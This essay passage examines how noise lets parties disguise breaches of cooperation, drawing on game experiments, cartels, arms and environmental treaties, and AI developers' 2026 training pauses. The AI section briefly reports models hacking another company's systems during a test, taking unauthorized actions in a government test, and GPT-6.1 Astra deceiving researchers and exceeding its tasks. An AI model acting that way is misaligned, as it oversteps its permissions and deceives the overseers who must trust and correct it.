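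Excuses were much more truthful here. When players could chat before every round, those whose action had produced a bad signal said they had cooperated in 15% of cases under public monitoring, and 84% of these reports were true. Under private monitoring, the figures were 31% and 75%. All these figures rest on few cases because they cover the last three interactions, when bad signals were rare.

Most of the difference probably comes from how often people cooperated, so it does not show that chatting made people honest. Players who had cooperated and received a good signal cooperated again in the next round 96% of the time. At that rate, about 73% of bad signals would be accidents, even before considering what players said. The excuses were believable mainly because few people were defecting. The option to stay silent probably helped too, since defectors could change the subject instead of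 confessing or lying. Players reported having defected in no more than about 1% of rounds.

Players rarely blamed chance for their own bad signal, though this was the most obvious excuse. After a first bad signal in an otherwise clean record, players used it in about 5% of their chat entries under public monitoring and about 4% under private monitoring, according to the online appendix to the version that Dvorak and Fehrler published in 2024. The two people who coded the chats often disagreed about this category, so the true figures may differ somewhat. Players more often reported their signals or payoffs, which let the partner work out what had happened.

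Players can also lie about being injured. Under private monitoring, only the receiver knows whether a signal was bad, and 14% of reports of a bad signal were untrue. A player who invents an injury may hope for compensation or an excuse to defect. Game theorists have designed equilibria in which players report signals truthfully, but these work only if players do equally well whichever signal they report, so that they have no reason to lie. Such an equilibrium existed in the Konstanz game, but most pairs began without any agreed plan for dealing with bad signals.

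Communication made players more lenient. Without it, players who had cooperated and received a bad signal cooperated again 43% of the time. When they could chat before every round, they did so 79% of the time under public monitoring and 73% under private monitoring. When they could chat only before the first round, cooperation started high but fell over 11 rounds by 31 percentage points under public monitoring and 35 under private monitoring. With chat before every round, it fell by 8 points under public monitoring and less than 1 under private monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler concluded that continued communication is important for keeping cooperation high when monitoring is imperfect, because players remain uncertain about what has happened.

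These results do not show that excuses were responsible, because pairs also used the chat to agree on cooperation, encourage each other and talk about unrelated things. In later rounds, sharing information about actions and signals had no statistically significant association with cooperation, whereas off-topic talk did. An experiment that limited communication to reports of signals would give a clearer answer. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) registered one in *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions*.

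### Evidence that the accused party does not control

Players in the experiment by Rand and colleagues could see each other's intentions. Few real partners can, but some may be able to check an excuse. Suppose an inspector confirms 90% of real accidents but also clears 10% of deliberate defections. At the rates in Nottingham, a favourable report would raise the chance that a claimed accident was real from 24% to 74% at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1.5, it would raise the chance from 8% to only 44%, so an excuse that passed inspection would still probably be false because so few of the excuses offered were true.

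The pattern of errors can sometimes reveal a defection without an inspection. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), signals were wrong 20% of the time, but in one treatment both players always produced the same signal if they had chosen the same action. If they had chosen different actions, the computer drew the two signals independently. Two cooperators might both appear to have defected, but they would never see different signals. A player who cooperated and saw different signals therefore knew that the partner had defected, whatever the partner claimed. A player who defected against a cooperator had a 68% chance of being exposed in this way.

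More than half of the subjects in this treatment used strategies that exploited the pattern, but cooperation was no higher than in a treatment with independent errors. Most of those who watched for different signals stopped cooperating for good as soon as they saw them, while players who could not be sure of a defection were more lenient. Players detected more defections with better evidence, but their harsher responses offset the benefit.

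## Evidence from cartels and treaties

In laboratory games, the computer records what each player meant to do. Firms and governments leave no such record, so it is much harder to tell how many of their breaches were deliberate. But they have far more at stake than subjects who earn $22. Before responding to a suspicious event, they can send auditors, question customers or study satellite photographs. A firm or government that wants to use noise as cover must also keep these investigations from exposing it.

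### Price wars on the railways

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s, before federal law banned cartels. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether its members had switched between collusion and competition or rates had just followed demand and costs. Price wars and weak demand both lower rates, but traffic rises in a price war and falls when demand is weak. Porter rejected the hypothesis that demand and costs alone explained the rates, so the price wars were real changes in how the railways behaved.

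A price war does not prove that anyone cheated, since weak demand alone can start one in Green and Porter's model. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compared this model with a rival theory in which firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, and found some support for Green and Porter. Ellison also examined whether the railways secretly cut prices. Secret cuts are hard to detect because a railway that carries more grain than usual at the official rate may be giving discounts or may have gained the extra business by chance. The evidence that cooperation broke down is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how often a member had cheated first.

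Later work helps explain what set off the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on commodity markets and competing transport to Porter's analysis. They found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets triggered the unstable periods, while regular cycles in demand did not. This makes sense if the railways were trying to interpret noisy signals, because only unpredictable changes in demand could hide cheating. A railway that loses traffic at a time of year when everyone does has no reason to suspect its partners, but an unexpected loss could be due to a secret discount.

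### Sugar refiners who investigated before retaliating

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s, left detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The notes show members discussing suspicious behaviour, which price statistics cannot show. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, found that the institute raised prices without fixing prices or output. It made refiners do business on the same terms so that price cuts would be easier to see. A refiner that keeps its official price can still undercut rivals by paying a customer's freight or allowing more time to pay, but these concessions stand out if everyone has to offer the same freight and credit terms.

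No set of rules could cover every concession, and members took advantage of the gaps. A refiner accused of cheating could often argue that the rules allowed what it had done. This cover differs from the noise in the experiments because the other refiners might know exactly what had happened and still disagree about whether it was a breach.

The refiners used their meetings to interpret and revise the agreement, explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and decide whether cheating had occurred. Some members cheated, but retaliation was limited. This does not fit models in which a bad signal automatically starts a price war, or models in which the threat of retaliation deters all cheating.

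Examining complaints before retaliating protects honest firms from undeserved punishment, but it also lets a cheater keep its new customers while the others deliberate. If the firms then close a loophole without punishing the firm that used it, a firm can gain by exploiting each loophole once. The refiners apparently preferred to tolerate some exploitation rather than risk a price war over every ambiguous case.

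The usefulness of the meetings depended on the information members brought. Economists often model a trade association as passing on figures that anyone can verify. In *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin argue that such models treat the association as a "black box", and that a workable exchange depends on practical choices about its design.

### Cartels that relied on their members' own figures

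Some cartels had little information about their members beyond what those members reported. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several in which firms sold to industrial customers at privately negotiated prices, so rivals could observe neither prices nor sales.

In the early 1990s, the five largest producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on a sales quota for each firm. They reported their sales each month to an employee of Ajinomoto, one of the five, who prepared a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less. The five main producers of citric acid had a similar arrangement. At a meeting in November 1991, they decided that Haarmann & Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

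These rules avoided arguments about intent. A firm might exceed its quota because it had secretly cut its price or because its customers happened to order more, but it had to compensate the others either way. An honest firm would sometimes pay compensation and sometimes receive it, and over time the two would roughly cancel out. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had worked in much the same way. A country paid $4 for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

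The payments gave firms a reason not to undercut each other. Suppose each of five firms pays $200 for every ton it sells, and the other four share the money equally. A firm that takes a one-ton order from a rival pays $200 and loses the $50 it would have received from the rival's payment, so the order costs it $250. But the firm can save the $200 by not reporting the sale, so the payments also give it a reason to lie about its sales.

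Firms sometimes lied to their cartel partners. Cheil, a lysine producer, told the European Commission that it had given its partners misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose employee kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its worldwide quota for 1992. One internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." In the citric acid cartel, Hoffmann-La Roche collected the other firms' figures before adding its own, which it could have adjusted in response.

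Under-reporting is difficult to disprove. A firm can show invoices for the sales it made, but it cannot prove that it made no others. The citric acid cartel used independent Swiss auditors, but Harrington and Skrzypacz note that firms could still hide sales from auditors. Such audits were not typical, and Harrington and Skrzypacz know of none documented in a domestic American cartel.

If everyone knew total demand, the reports would have to add up to it, and a shortfall would prove that somebody had lied, though not who. When demand is uncertain, a low total may be honest. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that a cartel can still make honesty worthwhile if a low total increases the chance that the agreement collapses. A firm will report truthfully when:

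increase in the chance of collapse × loss from collapse ≥ payment saved by lying

If hiding 1,000 tons of sales saves a firm $200,000 and the cartel's collapse would cost it $20 million, the lie has to raise the chance of collapse by at least one percentage point to deter the firm. The cartel therefore has to risk collapse whenever reported sales are low, even if every report is true.

If demand varies too much, honest cartels collapse so often that collusion is not worth maintaining. In the simplest version of the model, where all levels of demand within a range are equally likely, collusion is worth maintaining only if the highest possible demand is less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest, where n is the number of firms. This limit is three for a cartel of three firms and about 1.7 for a cartel of five, such as the lysine and citric acid cartels. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many real markets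 meet this condition because cartels can anticipate most changes in demand.

The model shows how self-reporting could work, but there is little evidence that cartels discussed what would happen if reports looked too low. The lysine cartel largely succeeded despite the false figures, and production in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to plan. The European Commission later compared the carbonless paper cartel's reported figures with real sales and found them accurate. Some firms exploited the cover of private sales, but not enough to destroy these cartels' agreements.

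### The dispute over treaty breaches

Governments break treaties too, and scholars disagree about how often they do so deliberately. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that most apparent breaches result instead from ambiguous wording, a government's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time needed to change an economy or society. They call these defences, in the legal sense of reasons that can excuse an apparent breach.

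Limited capacity affected compliance with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after countries signed it, only about half of the members had fully met the requirement to report their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that they lacked the necessary knowledge and technical skills. A government that wanted to conceal its use could have offered the same excuse. Technical help is a useful response because it enables honest governments to report and also removes this excuse for any government that is hiding its use.

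Chayes and Chayes believe that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They base this mainly on general familiarity with foreign affairs, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption because it helps people design better treaties. They also concede that governments relying on a convenient reading of a treaty often mix good faith with evasion.

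Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties but dispute the reason. They compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music. Governments also choose which commitments to make, and most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. A government gains almost nothing by breaking such a treaty, so its compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave under a more demanding one.

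Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain more from deeper tariff cuts, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains. To support a 5% cut, each country has to threaten to suspend the agreement for two periods after a breach. Even a threat to abandon it permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. Lenient responses may therefore work well under shallow treaties but fail under deeper ones.

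Several well-known treaties required less change than they seemed to. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, would have let the total number of weapons rise by 50% to 70%. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. As trade agreements became more demanding, enforcement became stronger. Countries had used authorized sanctions only once under the earlier world trade rules, but the World Trade Organization, created in 1995, made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

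Treaties at the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they required deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is plausible, but it also means these cases cannot show whether deep agreements need strong enforcement.

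### What deliberate breaches looked like

Downs and colleagues also examined why governments had broken demanding agreements. Their clearest case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. A ship's weight is hard to judge from outside, and several countries misstated it. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20% larger than announced. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity can explain such misstatements. According to a historian Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

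Some examples on their list are weaker than others. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, although the treaty limited ships of their type to 33,000. The United States relied on a clause allowing up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so this was at least partly a dispute about interpretation. The list also includes the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

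In trade disputes, governments do less to conceal deliberate breaches. Few governments claimed that Europe's subsidies for wheat flour and pasta resulted from confusion about the rules. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders want penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to let them protect an important industry when they need to. If so, governments may let a breach pass because they expect to want the same freedom themselves, rather than because they were deceived.

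Breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European air pollution agreement, are also hard to reconcile with the three innocent explanations. The protocol's wording is clear, its members had enough time to comply, and those with greater political capacity did not comply better. But one treaty cannot show how common wilful breaches are. Both sides in the dispute can find cases that suit them. They differ less in practice than it seems, because both value monitoring and disagree mainly about whether detection is enough without punishment.

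From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges remained far above the limit. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all shipowners complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, whereas a discharge could happen in the middle of an ocean. Ports could also detain ships that broke the new rule, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The reform made violations much harder to hide and raised the penalty at the same time, so its success does not show how much each change contributed.

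### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A Soviet radar station shows how tolerating an ambiguous act might encourage a clearer breach. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. It required the Soviet Union and the United States to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior might help to guide a forbidden defence system.

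The Soviet Union built some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border and could argue that this was still the edge of such a large country. The United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought American silence over the earlier radars contributed to this decision. A government testing how much its partner will overlook would be expected to act this way, but the observers were speculating, and the Soviet Union may have chosen the site for other reasons.

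Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted. Satellite images could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what its builders intended. The United States kept the treaty in force, raised the matter repeatedly and tied progress on future agreements to resolving it. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Leniency may have helped cause the problem, but patience combined with pressure solved it without losing the treaty. The United States could wait because the radar did not threaten the main bargain, that neither country would build a large missile defence.

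The United States also took advantage of uncertainty. While an earlier agreement not to conceal weapons from the other side's satellites was in force, it put opaque shelters over missile silos during work on them. In the 1980s it tested parts of a space-based missile defence under its own secret rules. Whether a test complied with these rules depended partly on design limits that an outside observer might not be able to see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests. US officials may well have applied the rules conscientiously, but the Soviet Union had no way to know.

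### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. An international convention had banned the development of biological weapons in 1975, so a leak could mean that the Soviet Union was violating it.

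The release of the spores was accidental, but the laboratory's weapons work was deliberate and illegal. Admitting the accident would have exposed that work, so officials blamed infected meat instead. Their story was believable because people can catch anthrax that way.

The Soviet government could also prevent outsiders from checking. According to the National Security Archive, an American research organization that publishes declassified documents, the authorities kept to the meat story and refused to let investigators visit Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners. The American agencies that made the Sverdlovsk accusation had also accused the Soviet side of using a poison known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. That charge proved unfounded, which made the true accusation about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who helped investigate yellow rain, also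 doubted the agencies' account of Sverdlovsk.

The meat story held up for more than a decade even though American officials rejected it from early on, because they could not prove it false without access to the city. It lasted until the Soviet Union broke up and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the military's role. Meselson and other researchers could then visit the city and interview victims' families.

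Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not be expected to make people ill in a line downwind of a laboratory, so the researchers concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from it. The meat explanation failed because officials could not change the pattern the accident had left. Even so, The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* reports that some Russian officials still maintain it.

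### Which breaches come to light

If the government had not changed, the Sverdlovsk deaths might still be recorded as an outbreak caused by bad meat. When cover succeeds, the breach looks like an ordinary accident or leaves no trace, so known cases understate how often firms and governments use noise as cover. Collections of exposed breaches overstate it, because historians, journalists and prosecutors pay more attention to deception than to honest mistakes.

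A made-up example shows how large these biases can be. Suppose that 60 of 100 breaches are deliberate and disguised, and 40 are innocent. Investigators recognize a fifth of the disguised ones as deliberate, while nine tenths of the innocent ones become known because nobody tries to hide them. A writer then compiles a book of scandals that includes every exposed deception but only 3 of the known innocent breaches.

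| | Deliberate | Innocent | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Breaches that investigators classify correctly | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| Breaches in the book | 12 | 3 | 80% |

Someone relying on the investigators' record would conclude that most breaches were innocent, while a reader of the book would conclude that most were deliberate. If investigators recorded the other 48 disguised breaches as accidents, only 12.5% of the breaches in their record would be listed as deliberate. Counting more cases of the same kind would not correct any of these figures. The dispute over treaties is hard to resolve partly for this reason and partly because governments choose which treaties to sign.

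The evidence on cartels has similar gaps. Much of what is known about the lysine and citric acid cartels comes from the authorities that caught them, and cartels that stayed hidden may have had more or less internal cheating. Cheil told a regulator that it had misled its partners, but a firm facing a fine may benefit from presenting itself as a disloyal member of the cartel. Ajinomoto's memo about hiding 1,000 tons is better evidence because its author was not writing for the authorities.

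The most useful evidence would come from checks that do not depend on suspicion, such as audits of randomly chosen firms or archives that open in full after a government falls. The European Commission's comparison of reported and real sales in the carbonless paper cartel comes close, because it could have revealed honest reporting as easily as fraud. However, it covers only one cartel, which had already been caught.

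## Evidence from AI developers' pause commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced pauses in the second half of 2026. These pauses show how little a developer can see of what its rival is doing, and how much room the companies' promises leave for interpretation. They cannot show how often a developer would cheat on a joint agreement, because the two companies acted separately and had no such agreement to break.

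### What a pause can stop

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks by trial and error and gets rewards for success. The developer can then use the model in its own research, sell access to it, or both. A developer can pause one of these stages while the others continue.

In late summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a pause in training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a British government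 test.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes between the further measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November. The company moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve later ones.

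| What stops | Example | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining runs | Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | The announcement, and perhaps a late product |
| Further training of unreleased models | OpenAI for two weeks, Anthropic for several | The announcement |
| Only runs above a certain size | Hypothetical | Perhaps new data centres, but not how the company uses them |
| Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic's 14-day wait | The announcement |
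| General release | Anthropic's pause on new frontier models | That no product has appeared |

A rival can check directly only whether a product has appeared. For everything else it depends on what the company or its staff disclose.

A limit on size would also need a definition of size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that triples both its computing power and what it gets out of each unit of that power, for a ninefold gain. A company that promised not to use more computing power could still make the threefold gain from better methods and argue that it had kept its word.

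### Accidents, misreadings and loose wording

In most of the experiments described earlier, doubt came from a chance event, such as a computer reversing a player's move. Developers have accidents too, since neither company meant its models to attack real systems. But a large training run takes a lot of equipment and many decisions, so a company caught running one during a pause could hardly claim to have started it by mistake. An accident could excuse only a small breach, such as an engineer restarting a job that the pause covered.

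Misreading is more likely, even when the company is open about its actions. Three news stories on November 30 covered the same essay by Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the delay in pretraining. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the pause in releases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the delay in training as a pause in the release of the next model. A rival would study the essay, but would still have to rely on Amodei's account of what Anthropic's computers were doing in the meantime.

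Companies also slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with staff in September, while the company was refusing new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power. Such a shortage could delay a model as easily as a pause could. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A developer whose chips were fully booked could reverse the usual use of noise as cover by presenting the delay as restraint and asking its rivals to slow down in return.

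Loose wording causes a different problem, because a rival may know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it was a breach. The sugar refiners had this trouble with their rules on concessions. More observations do not resolve the disagreement. Random errors average out over a long record, but a developer that reads "training" to mean only pretraining will apply that reading every time. Even "pause" has several meanings. OpenAI now has a monitoring system that automatically pauses a model's activity if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes, while Amodei uses the word for a halt to all AI development, which he opposes. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, Altman has written that pacing is not stopping.

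The experiments are therefore least informative about the kind of doubt that developers could exploit most easily. The treaty dispute is a closer comparison, since governments often defended an apparent breach by pointing to the treaty's text.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

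Rivals learned from this that OpenAI would not release one model, but not whether it had stopped training, was using the shelved model in its own research, or had started on a successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its work on new models had not stopped.

OpenAI broke no promise here, because it had committed only to withholding one model. But if a rival had mistaken that decision for a general pause and slowed down in response, it would have lost time for nothing, and OpenAI would have gained from the mistake without deceiving anyone.

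The decision is modest evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss for safety. The company gave up a launch, but it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Customers might also have disliked a model that deceived its developers.

A withheld model can be harder for outsiders to track. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the processes it describes apply to externally deployed models, and only "in some cases" to internal use. A shelved model is still subject to some rules, because the company's older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic seems to have recognized the gap between release and research. In an October roadmap, it treated the speed of research separately from the deployment of dangerous models and planned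 a policy on research speed by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional pause commitment is a developer's promise to halt some AI work if stated conditions hold. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two that depend on the company's competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or which dramatically accelerate AI progress. The version of the policy containing them took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

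The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay its own work until it can do so.

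If the evidence about rivals is unclear, neither promise applies. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will "not have enough information" to tell, and will have to use its judgement. The second condition is especially hard to meet because it covers all the relevant competitors. A company that is 90% confident about each of three rivals, and treats those three judgements as independent, is only about 73% confident about all three.

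A few weeks before Amodei's November essay, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, as Constantin reported. That counts in its favour, because Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a company looking for an excuse could have used that difficulty to deny meeting it. But meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay. Amodei wrote in the essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore say in good faith that it lacks clear evidence of a safe lead, but a company that simply wanted to continue would make the same claim.

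Rivals could also exploit promises of this kind by manipulating what Anthropic can observe. A competitor could understate its progress so that Anthropic believed it had a safe lead and ought to delay, or exaggerate its own safeguards so that Anthropic held back to match them. In both cases, the more faithfully Anthropic kept its promises, the more time it would lose. The policy limits the damage by requiring strong evidence, but this also makes the promises less likely to apply when they should.

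OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts the burden of proof on OpenAI if it wants to respond to a competitor by changing its own requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

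Anthropic therefore has to hold back only if it has good evidence about its competitors, whereas OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has such evidence. This makes OpenAI's policy harder to abuse through ambiguity alone. However, OpenAI's clause covers the level of safeguards and does not promise a pause, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

Google DeepMind's chief executive has voiced a similar concern about rivals. Semafor reported that he and Amodei both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

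### Disputes over what the companies promised

Anthropic's earlier policy did not depend on rivals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the policy set out capability levels, the protections each would require, and a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy with its present approach in February 2026.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard this as a broken commitment. Anthropic itself acknowledges that the earlier commitment applied whatever other developers did, so their view does not depend on a strained reading of the old text. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

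Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". It also argues that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, no developer has yet paused while others pressed on without strong protections.

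Both sides have a point. A right to revise a policy makes a revision legitimate under the company's own rules, but it does not help anyone who relied on the earlier version and expected it to hold when it became hard to keep. The episode is weak evidence about noise as cover for defection, because Anthropic openly announced the change, published the new text and recorded the differences. A company that can openly rewrite a promise has less need to break it in secret. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, most with minor changes, which suggests how easily a company can revise a voluntary commitment.

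Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause on rivals also drew criticism. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the framework was too vague about the assurance it required to be much of a commitment. OpenAI's answer is in the clause's conditions, which at least require it to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. An outside critic could hold the company to that requirement, but would find it much harder to contest whether an adjustment "meaningfully" increases the overall risk.

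The companies disclosed the training pauses themselves, and critics of the policies relied on the published text. None of these episodes shows whether a developer would fake a pause, because a successful fake would look real to outsiders.

### What carries over from the laboratory

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. The comparison is useful for a long mutual pause, but it fits the pauses of summer 2026 poorly, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training without waiting for a deal. Both had just seen their models attack real systems and blamed the attacks on their reinforcement learning, so each had its own reason to pause for repairs. Keeping to such a short pause is weak evidence of how a company would behave in a longer one that only its rivals wanted, much as compliance with a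 shallow treaty is weak evidence of compliance with a deep one.

Another difference is that the counting rules described earlier need dozens of rounds to separate bad luck from cheating, while developers may agree to a long pause only once. Inspectors could partly make up for this by checking many times within a single pause. If each random check had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden training run, ten independent checks would have an 89% chance of exposing it. But if the company had put the run in a data centre that the inspectors did not know about, the checks would not be independent, and all ten would miss it. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the advantage of building up a record, since it recurs with every model that advances the frontier. Nolan reported that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

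The stakes may also be too uneven for retaliation to work. In the Harvard experiment, retaliation could take back nearly all of the gain from an opening defection. A developer that trains in secret could keep much of what it gains. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for this reason. If a rival were three months behind and kept training at full speed through a six-week pause by the leader, it would close almost half the gap. The fear of being caught deters such a rival only if:

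chance of discovery in time × loss if discovered ≥ value of the hidden lead

Suppose discovery would cost a developer $20 billion in lost business and penalties. If the hidden lead is worth $5 billion, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the lead is worth $25 billion, even certain discovery would not deter it. The timing of discovery also matters, because AI that speeds up AI research could make an early lead grow before anyone responded to it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate a situation the experiments never tested, in which one defection could be worth more than the rest of the game.

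A hidden lead still carries some risk of exposure. If a company released a much better model two weeks after a pause ended, its rivals would want to know when it had trained the model. The company could reply that it had done most of the work before the pause or had found a more efficient method, and either might be true. It could also avoid the question by using the model only in its own research, where much of the value may lie.

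A developer deciding how lenient to be with a suspected rival faces a similar comparison. Suppose it sees signs that the rival has kept training, and could get a reliable answer by waiting a month. Waiting loses it a month's ground if the suspicion is right, while resuming training at once ends a working pause if the suspicion is wrong. When the pause is worth three times as much to the developer as the month, waiting is better unless the chance of a breach is above 75%. When the month is worth three times as much as the pause, that limit falls to 25%. A month's ground matters more in a closer race, so leniency becomes harder to justify even if the evidence of cheating stays the same.

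A company cannot train a large model without many people knowing, which gives it a reason to be honest that laboratory subjects lack. If 200 employees knew of a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. A company that wanted to cheat would therefore try to limit how many people knew, or mislead most of those involved about what the work was.

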